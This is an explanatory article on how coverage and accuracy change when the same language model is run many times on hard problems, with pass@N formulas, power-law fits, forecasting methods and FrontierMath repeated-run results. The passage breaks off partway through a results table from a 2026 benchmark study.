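# Returns to running more copies of the same AI model on hard problems

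## What it means to add copies of one model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that training produces once and that any number of computers can then load. An operator can therefore try to get more out of a model by running it more times on the same problem. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, made up to a million attempts at a single problem, and *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports that its results were still improving at that number.

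The returns to adding copies are the problems that N copies solve but one copy does not. They vary greatly with what the operator does with the N outputs, and their apparent size also depends on which single system they are compared with.

### Why two runs of the same model differ

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of AI models. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the output is complete. Because each drawn token becomes part of the input to the next step, two runs that first differ at the tenth token may reason quite differently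 from there and reach different answers.

A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If $z_i$ is the score of token i, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at T = 1 one token has a probability of 0.8 and the only other possible token has 0.2. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 1, so the sampler almost always picks it.

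The random draws come from a generator that computes a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Running the model again with the same seed, prompt and arithmetic reproduces the output exactly. Different seeds give different draws from the same probabilities.

Runs of the same model on the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different outputs. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

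The cause is rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the batch's size, which varies with traffic. Occasionally the altered digits change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the engineers removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, studied the same problem across different hardware, software and levels of numerical precision, and found that low precision is a neglected cause of differing outputs.

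Callers can no longer choose the temperature on many of the newest commercial models. OpenAI asks developers to remove the parameter whenever a model reasons before it answers (*Using GPT-6*), and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no mode without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any value other than the default, and setting a temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anyone who wants varied attempts from these models has to repeat the request or reword it.

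### Samples, copies and agents

A sample is one complete output that the model produces for a prompt. A copy, or instance, is one run of the model. If each run produces one output, running ten copies is the same as drawing ten samples. All copies have the same weights, and therefore the same training, so they differ only in their random draws and in the text they are given.

An agent is a copy that works in a loop with tools. It issues a command, ordinary software executes the command and returns the result, and the copy continues. One attempt by an agent is the whole sequence of these steps. Brown and colleagues ran up to 250 such attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports and change requests from software projects on GitHub. In each attempt, the model used a program for searching and editing code.

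Some researchers use the word "agent" more loosely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count every repeated query to a model as an agent in *More Agents Is All You Need*. In their basic method, up to 40 agents answer the same question independently and then a vote decides the answer, so the claim in their title is mostly about voting.

Separate runs are independent in the narrow sense that, once the problem is fixed, the random draws in one run don't influence those in another. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on measuring coding agents, lists this among the assumptions behind the standard metric. Copies still tend to be right and wrong on the same problems, an effect called error correlation, because the same weights determine their chances of success.

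### Four ways to use N copies

The operator can keep any answer that a checker accepts. A checker is anything that tells right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof. With a checker, only one of the N attempts needs to be correct.

When no checker exists, the copies can vote. Researchers call this self-consistency when the most common answer among samples from one model wins. Li and colleagues extended the idea to programs, which rarely match word for word, by choosing the program most similar to all the others. For a vote to succeed, the right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one, so one correct copy is not enough. When the right answer is the most common, extra voters help, much as in Condorcet's jury theorem about majorities.

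In best-of-n, a judge model scores N candidate answers and the operator returns the one with the highest score. Like a checker, a judge can pick out a single correct answer, but it can also pick a wrong one, and a larger set contains more wrong answers that could score highest.

In the arrangements above, the copies work separately, but they can also communicate. In a debate, copies read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Copies can also divide the work, with one splitting a task into parts and handing these to others. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to delegate to subagents that work in parallel, and in October 2026 Anthropic added a feature that lets an agent write a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. Anthropic's example is a review of hundreds of documents. Dividing the work differs from the other arrangements because the copies no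 longer all attempt the same problem. It mainly offers speed and room for tasks too large for a single run.

The choice among these arrangements matters a great deal even when the samples come from the same model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 short programming problems. With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7% of them. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the researchers kept the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, a crude judge, and 77.5% when they used the problems' own tests to pick.

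The gap can be even wider on math word problems, which have no automatic checker. Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from a benchmark called MATH. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from voting or a judge rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of the right answers were probably lucky, since the benchmark compares only the final answer, but luck can explain only a fraction of a gap that size.

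### What counts as beating one instance

The easiest baseline to beat is a single attempt by the same model. Comparing N copies with it shows whether the extra runs help at all, but not whether the improvement justifies using about N times the computation.

It is therefore fairer to compare N copies with one instance that gets N times the computation. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, make this comparison practical. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. One long run can build on its earlier steps and correct them, while N short runs each start from nothing. The copies can finish sooner because they can all work at once, and they save a little computation because the server needs to process a shared prompt only once. The comparison is harder to make at large N because a single run has limits. Claude Opus 5.5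 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so a single instance that is allowed many more tokens has to spread its work over several responses.

The last baseline is a better model, ideally at the same cost. Brown and colleagues compared 2024 models on SWE-bench Lite. Five attempts per issue with the cheap DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues for about 11 dollars in total, while one attempt per issue solved 26.7% for 51 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.0% for 39 dollars with GPT-4o. The weaker model solved more issues for less money, but an issue counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's tests. A developer without such tests would still have to find the attempt that works.

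The result also depends on the task. In the same study, the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 covered more problems than the 70-billion-weight version with the same number of arithmetic operations on two sets of mathematical word problems and one of formal proofs. In competitive programming, the larger model almost always covered more.

Li and colleagues found that 15 voting copies of Llama2-13B about matched one copy of Llama2-70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Judging roughly by number of weights, the 15 copies needed about 2.8 times as much computation as the larger model (15 × 13 = 195 billion against 70 billion), so the larger model reached about the same accuracy with less computation. On the Codex programming problems, 40 copies of the smaller model reached 18%, against 24% for one copy of the larger. Whether copies do better in comparisons like these depends as much on the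 baseline as on the copies.

### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Let p be the probability that one attempt by a given model solves a given problem. It differs from problem to problem. The average of p over a set of problems is the model's pass@1, the share that it solves on average with one attempt each. Pass@N, or coverage, is the share of problems that at least one of N attempts solves. All N attempts at a problem fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, which gives

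$$\text{pass@}N = \text{average over problems of } \left[\,1-(1-p)^N\,\right]$$

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes this model and how averaging the curves for a benchmark's problems gives the curve for the whole benchmark.

Nobody observes p directly, and the obvious way of estimating pass@N goes wrong. Suppose p is 0.5 and a researcher draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. The samples contain no, one or two correct answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the researcher puts the observed success rate into the formula, the estimate is 0, 0.75 or 1, which averages 0.625. Chen and colleagues avoid the error by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing the fraction of all possible groups of N samples that contain at least one success:

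$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

In the small case this gives 0, 1 or 1, with the correct average of 0.75. They used 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@N up to N = 100. The n in the formula must count separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* objects to evaluations that instead use the number of test cases for a single program, which measures something else.

The value of p also depends on the settings. For a Codex model with 679 million weights, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which is worth some loss in average quality when a checker can identify a correct one.

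For the purpose of adding copies, a problem is hard when p is low for the model in question, even if people find it easy. Chen and colleagues give three example problems for the 12-billion-parameter Codex. The model had a p of 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a text, in which a given function rotates each group of three characters by one place. A programmer might solve the last problem in a minute, since running the same function twice more restores the text.

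Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, and p is its chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. For 50 of the problems p = 0.9, for 30 p = 0.1, and for 20 p = 0. One attempt at each problem solves 45 + 3 + 0 = 48 of them on average, so pass@1 is 48%. Pass@1 would also be 48% if every problem had p = 0.48, but adding copies would then have a quite different effect.

A p of exactly zero is a simplification. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples, so p = 0 means a chance of success too small to matter in any practical number of attempts. The example also specifies only how often attempts succeed, not what the failed ones look like. What they look like makes no difference with a perfect checker, but it can decide the outcome of a vote, because wrong answers are easier to outvote when they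 differ from one another.

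## Many attempts with a reliable checker

With a perfect checker, the value of running N copies depends only on N and on each problem's p, the chance that a single attempt solves it. Wrong attempts use computation but do no other harm. No method that picks one answer from N separate attempts can score higher than coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, because it can't pick a right answer that no attempt produced.

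### The formula for one problem

For a single problem, pass@N is 1 minus the probability that every attempt fails:

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | ~100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
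| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

As long as N is much smaller than 1/p, doubling the number of copies almost doubles the chance of success. At N = 1/p the chance is about 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts. Codex had p = 0.005 on a text-unscrambling problem, so it would need about 200 attempts for a 63% chance and 600 for 95%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, running one more copy after N attempts raises the chance of solving the problem by $p(1-p)^N$, the probability that the first N attempts fail and the next one succeeds. For a given N, this gain is largest when $p = 1/(N+1)$. With 99 copies already running, the hundredth helps most on problems that the model solves about once in a hundred tries. It adds almost nothing on problems with $p = 0.5$, which the first 99 copies almost certainly solve, and very little on problems with $p = 0.00001$.

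### From one problem to a benchmark

In the earlier example, p was 0.9 for 50 of the 100 problems, 0.1 for 30 and 0 for 20. One attempt per problem solves 48 on average. Ten attempts per problem solve practically all of the first 50 and 65% of the next 30, or about 69.5 in total. A hundred attempts per problem solve about 80, which is the maximum because p is 0 for the other 20.

If all 100 problems had p = 0.48, one attempt would again solve 48, but ten attempts would solve 99.9. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on how models reason under limits on output length, explains that pass@N rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, so its average over unequal problems is lower than its value at the average p (Jensen's inequality). Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula therefore tends to overestimate what more copies can do.

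The impossible problems also take most of the computation. Suppose the operator runs attempts one after another, stops when the checker accepts one, and gives up after 100. The 50 easy problems then use about 56 attempts in total, the 30 harder ones about 300, and the 20 impossible ones 2,000, or about 85% of all attempts. Running all the copies at once saves time but loses the computation saved by stopping early.

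### Coverage on five benchmarks

*Large Language Monkeys* made these curves a research subject. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem with two sizes of Llama 3 on 128 problems from GSM8K, 128 from MATH, 130 from MiniF2F, and 140 from CodeContests. MiniF2F consists of mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems with test cases. On SWE-bench Lite, the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per issue to limit the cost. Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt, so the attempts differed only because of random sampling.

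They then ran smaller models on MATH and CodeContests, including Google's Gemma and models from Pythia, an open family of eight that range from 70 million to 12 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Model | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |
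| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all eight sizes | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

GPT-4o beat the two Llama models and DeepSeek on every task when each model had one attempt, but with enough attempts all three passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also beat the best published single-attempt result at the time, 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pythia's scores stayed at zero even with ten thousand attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that it saw too little code in training.

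The figures for GSM8K and MATH may include lucky guesses, because only the final answer had to match the answer key. The researchers read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in 96. Even on problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its attempts, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the other four belonged to one problem with a wrong answer in the key. That was the only one of the 128 problems on which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the key in 10,000 attempts. The check supports the Llama figures for GSM8K, but it is weak evidence about Pythia-160M, a tiny model that had 10,000 guesses at each answer in MATH.

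Tests for programs can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 34 issues in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%) gave different verdicts on the same code from one run to the next. For 30 of them, even the official solution sometimes failed. The researchers ran those tests 11 times and took the majority verdict. The curve had the same trend when they left the 34 issues out. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

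Coverage falls when a test rejects correct solutions. Tests that sometimes accept wrong solutions become a bigger problem as N grows, because the formula also applies to false passes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a wrong program that passes, the chance of at least one false pass in 100 attempts is 63%. If the model can't solve the problem at all, every program that passes is wrong.

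### A power law made of exponentials

Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve fits coverage on most tasks:

$$\text{pass@}N \approx e^{-aN^{-b}}$$

Here a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each model and benchmark. The negative logarithm of coverage is $aN^{-b}$, a power law in N, which is a straight line on log-log axes. For Pythia-12B on MATH, the fitted values are a = 4.113 and b = 0.370, which give coverage of 1.6% with one attempt, 17% with 10, 47% with 100, 73% with 1,000 and 87% with 10,000.

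The curve is only an approximation. For Pythia-160M, the fitted values (a = 6.591, b = 0.280) give 0.14% for one attempt and 61% for 10,000, whereas Brown and colleagues measured 0.27% and 57%. The fit was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs.

A power law is surprising here because, on a single problem, each further attempt multiplies the failure probability $(1-p)^N$ by the same factor, so it falls exponentially. When N is large, the negative logarithm of pass@N is almost equal to the failure probability, so it should fall exponentially too. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Pythia samples on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that it does for each problem. But the curve for the whole benchmark fell much more slowly, as a power law.

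Their explanation lies in how p varies from problem to problem. Let f(p) be the density of p, so that f(p) dp is the share of problems whose p lies in a narrow range of width dp. The share of the benchmark still unsolved after N attempts is then

$$1-\text{pass@}N=\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

The factor $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$ for small p, and it is almost zero unless p is of the order of 1/N or less. After many attempts, only the values of f very near p = 0 still matter. Suppose that f(p) is approximately $C p^{b-1}$ there, for some constants C and b. Substituting u = Np gives

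$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1}e^{-Np}\,dp = C N^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on N. (Extending the upper limit of p from 1 to infinity changes almost nothing, since the integrand is tiny beyond p = 1.) So the unsolved share is a power law in N, with an exponent b set by the shape of f near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If coverage follows the power law at large N, then f must behave like $p^{b-1}$ near zero, provided that f is reasonably smooth there and no block of problems has p exactly 0.

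The beta distribution is a convenient example. It is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad B(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Near zero this behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, and the unsolved share for large N is

$$1-\text{pass@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

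The exponent is α, and β affects only the constant in front. If α is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the benchmark has many nearly impossible problems. If α is above 1, such problems are rare. Halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is twice as many when α = 1, four times when α = 0.5, and 32 times when α = 0.2.

The uniform distribution, with α = β = 1, shows how much the unsolved share depends on the hardest problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after N attempts is exactly 1/(N+1), which is about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. Without the hardest tenth of the problems, p runs evenly from 0.1 to 1, and its mean rises only from 0.5 to 0.55. But the unsolved share after a hundred attempts is then less than one in a million, and it falls exponentially from there. In the full benchmark,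 the problems still unsolved at large N come almost entirely from the hardest tenth, because the others are solved early.

The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. Across the Pythia family on MATH, the fitted b rises with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. Brown and colleagues noticed that the curves of related models look like the same S-shaped curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, so that moving from one level of coverage to another takes about the same multiple of samples for each model. This can only be roughly true for Pythia, because a pure shift would change a but not b. If the fitted exponents are right, the larger models have higher coverage with a single attempt and also gain more from each tenfold increase in attempts.

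Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures for why the density of p would have the required shape. People who design benchmarks want a spread of difficulty, with few problems that are trivial or hopeless, and researchers are more likely to report a clean power law than a messy curve. Neither gives much reason to expect the same law on problems that nobody chose for a benchmark. The power law must also break down on any finite benchmark. Once N is well above 1 divided by the smallest nonzero p, every solvable problem is solved with near certainty and the curve is flat.

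### Forecasting the curve from few samples

Running ten thousand attempts per problem is expensive, so researchers want to predict pass@N from a few dozen. The unbiased estimator of Chen and colleagues can't do this because it needs at least N samples per problem. The most common shortcut is to estimate coverage at small N, draw a straight line through the points on logarithmic axes, and extend it.

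The 100-problem example shows what can go wrong. A power law that passes through the true values at N = 1 and N = 10 has b ≈ 0.31, and it continues like this:

| Attempts per problem | True number solved | Power law through the first two values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 83.5 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 91.5 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 95.7 |

A power law of this form always approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it can't describe a benchmark in which some problems are impossible for the model (p = 0). The first ten attempts don't reveal the ceiling that these problems set, and researchers can't easily identify them. A problem with p = 0.05 fails ten times in a row 60% of the time, and it then looks the same as an impossible one. Even after 10,000 straight failures, p could be as high as about 0.0003 at the 95% confidence level.

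The straight-line method also has statistical faults, described in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but the estimates of pass@1, pass@2 and so on all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their noise varies with N. The law may also hold only at large N, in which case the line follows whatever term dominates at small N. In the paper's tests, the method often forecast coverage above 100%.

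Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed fitting the distribution of p first and computing the curve from the integral. This method can use problems with no successes. With n samples per problem, the exact p of each such problem is unknown, but the number of them shows how much of the distribution lies below roughly 1/n. On artificial data with a known exponent, the method had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line fit, and it reached the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

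Kazdan and colleagues, a team that shares several members with the earlier one, then found that this method underestimates coverage at large N, because it sorts the observed success rates into bins that distort the fit near zero. They replaced it with a beta-binomial fit, which works directly on the counts. If p follows a beta distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts at a problem is

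$$\Pr[s]=\binom{n}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\;n-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The researcher chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and the forecast for any N follows:

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\;\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, for example, the average p over the benchmark is 0.25. A problem with no successes in ten attempts then has an expected p of about 0.04 (0.5 divided by 12) rather than its observed success rate of zero.

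Their other change is to send each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. They do this because the forecast at large N depends on problems with small p, and telling p = 0.25 from p = 0.75 barely improves it. They tested the two changes together on MATH and CodeContests, using the samples from *Large Language Monkeys*. In the main comparison, they gave each method 10,000 samples for a whole benchmark, or 50 to 100 per problem, and compared the forecasts with coverage computed from 10,000 samples per problem. Their forecasts were the closest to that coverage across models and datasets. On these data they could not separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit, but the rule clearly helped on artificial data with a few very hard problems.

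The method still assumes that p is above zero for every problem. A beta distribution has no block of problems at exactly zero, so its forecast also climbs to 100% eventually, however slowly. The sampling rule also handles impossible problems badly. They never record a success, so once every other problem has one, all further attempts go to them. Even with unlimited samples, the fitted curve may not match the real one, as Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark's mix of difficulties may not resemble any beta distribution. The forecasts are most reliable within about a factor of ten of the sampled range, and least reliable for judging whether a problem is solvable at all.

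### Reasoning models and agents with tools

For mathematics and programming, both forecasting papers reuse samples from 2024, so they improve the statistical methods for estimating the law without showing that it holds for newer models. The samples were also short. Brown and colleagues allowed at most 200 tokens for a Lean proof, 512 for a word problem and 1,024 for a contest program, and a reasoning model may write many times that before it answers. The formula for a single problem still applies, since it needs only independent attempts and a fixed p, but the distribution of p across problems, and therefore the exponent, may be quite different.

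For a model that reasons at length, p also depends on how long each attempt may run. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* takes this into account. It counts successes among ten samples per question at each of six limits between 128 and 4,096 tokens, fits a beta-binomial across all six, and predicts pass@N for N from 1 to 10. That range is too short to test a power law, but it does bring out the choice that an operator faces between longer attempts and more of them. Take an attempt with success probability p₁ and another, twice as long, with p₂. For the same number of tokens, the longer attempts win when

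$$p_2 > 1-(1-p_1)^2$$

One long attempt is better than two independent short ones only if its success probability, p₂, is higher than the probability that at least one of the short attempts succeeds. If each short attempt succeeds with probability p₁ = 0.1, p₂ must be above 0.19. Which option is better can vary between problems in the same benchmark.

In Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench Lite runs, an agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 29.6% with five. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58%, so the issues must differ greatly in difficulty for the model. A power law fitted to the one-attempt and five-attempt results predicts 64% at 250 attempts, but the measured figure was 56%. The fit is crude because it uses only two points, and the set has only 300 issues. Still, we would expect the power law to overestimate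 if the model had no real chance on some of the issues.

In the same runs, the cost of each additional solved issue rose steeply. At 0.72 cents per attempt, the first attempt at all 300 issues cost about 2 dollars, or 5 cents for each issue solved. The next four attempts at each issue solved about 41 more at 21 cents each. The following 245 solved about 79 more at nearly 7 dollars each, some 150 times the cost per solved issue of the first attempt.

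All of these curves describe independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its failures or repairs a program after seeing the test results, because p then changes from one attempt to the next. Brown and colleagues say that such feedback, along with more varied prompts, would likely improve their own setup. Each attempt would use more compute and might succeed more often. An agent that runs the tests and corrects its code already does part of this within a single attempt, so its p includes several tries and is higher before any extra copies are run.

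## Hard problems that repeated runs do not solve

The coverage curves in *Large Language Monkeys* came from 2024 models that wrote short answers. Researchers have since run reasoning models and agents repeatedly on much harder problems, and some of those problems stay unsolved after dozens of runs. Such a problem may be beyond the model, it may only need a few hundred more attempts, or its answer key may be wrong.

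### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) measures this in detail. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult math problems, sorted into four tiers, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. The study used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Most of their answers are large integers or complicated exact expressions, which a model has almost no chance of guessing, so the answer key works as a checker.

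An Epoch researcher ran GPT-5 on every problem 32 times, at medium reasoning effort with about a million tokens per attempt. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, which can also search the web, 16 times, and Epoch graded the answers.

| Runs per problem | GPT-5: solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent: solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | | 80 (27%) | |
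| 2 | 101 (35%) | 5.4 | 99 (34%) | 6.9 |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 4.5 | 117 (40%) | 5.9 |
| 8 | 123 (43%) | 3.3 | 130 (45%) | 4.8 |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 2.1 | 142 (49%) | 4.0 |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | 1.5 | | |

Eight runs of GPT-5 solved 43% of the problems, whereas they would have solved about 94% if every problem had a 29% chance of being solved on each run. Each further doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the one before. Epoch AI extrapolated that pattern and estimated that GPT-5 would gain half a point from the next doubling and nothing after that, so the share of problems solved at least once would stay below 50%. ChatGPT Agent would gain about six more points, reaching a ceiling of roughly 55%.

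The ceiling for GPT-5 is more robust than the one for ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent's gains also fit a rule in which each doubling of the number of runs adds 83% as much coverage as the previous doubling, which would put its ceiling near 68%. The same kind of rule for GPT-5, with a ratio of about 70%, still gives a ceiling just under 50%. Epoch could not rule out that coverage keeps rising indefinitely, but very slowly.

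The study then pooled 127 runs, including older ones by o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and other models. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The pool was less varied than its size suggests, because 140 of the 165 had been solved by at least two of its six groups of runs. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group did, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14. Epoch attributes those 14 to the agent's web search, since some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results.

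Epoch estimated a ceiling of 70% for all these models by adding about 7 points for the expected further gains of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 more for the rest. The estimate is generous because Epoch assumed that these gains would not overlap. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, Epoch concluded that about 20% of FrontierMath was out of reach for the models of October 2025.

### What a series of failures proves

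The largest p that is still compatible with N failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance of N straight failures 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a model fails a problem N times in a row, the 95% upper limit on p, its chance of solving the problem in one attempt, is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Failures alone never show that p is zero. After 20 failures p could still be about 14%, after 32 failures 9%, and after 132 failures 2.2%. If p were at the upper limit, another N attempts would have a 95% chance of solving the problem.

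Epoch AI ran such a test. It picked ten problems at random from those that no run of any model had solved, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. None succeeded, bringing the total to 132 failures per problem, so each has a p below about 2.2%. Some of these problems could still be ones that Epoch would count as within reach. Its example is a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is 1/1,024, the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, and 132 attempts would include a success only about 12% of the time.

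The ten problems are also a small sample of the 125 that remained unsolved. If GPT-5 would have solved a share q of those 125 within 100 more attempts, a random ten would include none of them with probability of about $(1-q)^{10}$, which drops below 5% only when q exceeds 26%. The test is therefore compatible with about 32 more solvable problems, or 11% of the benchmark. As Epoch claimed, it does rule out a large reserve of problems that GPT-5 could solve with a hundred more tries.

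The other problems in the benchmark give a better idea of what to expect. GPT-5 had 160 problems left after 16 runs, and the next 16 runs solved four of them (2.5%). ChatGPT Agent had 160 left after eight runs, and the next eight solved 12 (7.5%). At these values of N, the typical p for a problem on this benchmark that is still unsolved after N runs is therefore far below the limit of 3/N.

### How much of the ceiling came from faulty problems

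If a problem's answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will be marked wrong on every attempt. When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%, so its 10% allowance for errors looked cautious.

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–4. The corrected set, released in June, revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and describes errors found in its own benchmark in a similar way.

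The totals only loosely limit how much of the ceiling was due to faulty problems. If the same 42% fault rate held in Tiers 1–3, about 122 of their 290 problems were faulty. If the faults were spread evenly over solved and unsolved problems, about 53 of the 125 unsolved ones were faulty, and the models still solved only 57% of the sound problems. If all the faults were among the unsolved problems, only about three of those were sound, and the models solved nearly every sound problem.

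The truth probably lies between these cases. When the answer is a large integer, a run is unlikely to match a wrong answer key by accident, so faulty problems are more likely to go unsolved. But a run can read an ambiguous problem as its author did, or repeat the author's mistake, and be marked correct. Either way, several of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times were probably faulty, and failures on those problems don't measure GPT-5's ability.

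Some correct answers were marked wrong because the answer key was faulty. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that graders found faults in two problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and credited the model with solving both. In the Leipzig benchmark, the question writers changed four answers during the later rounds of testing, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

### How much luck is left in a single run

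Other studies from 2026 also ran models several times on hard problems, and their results differ widely.

For the Leipzig benchmark, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with definite answers. Stump and colleagues had three models attempt each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its runs but solved 44 questions at least once. It solved 19 of those 44 in at most three of the 20 runs.

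| Correct runs out of 20 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 questions | 60 | 56 |
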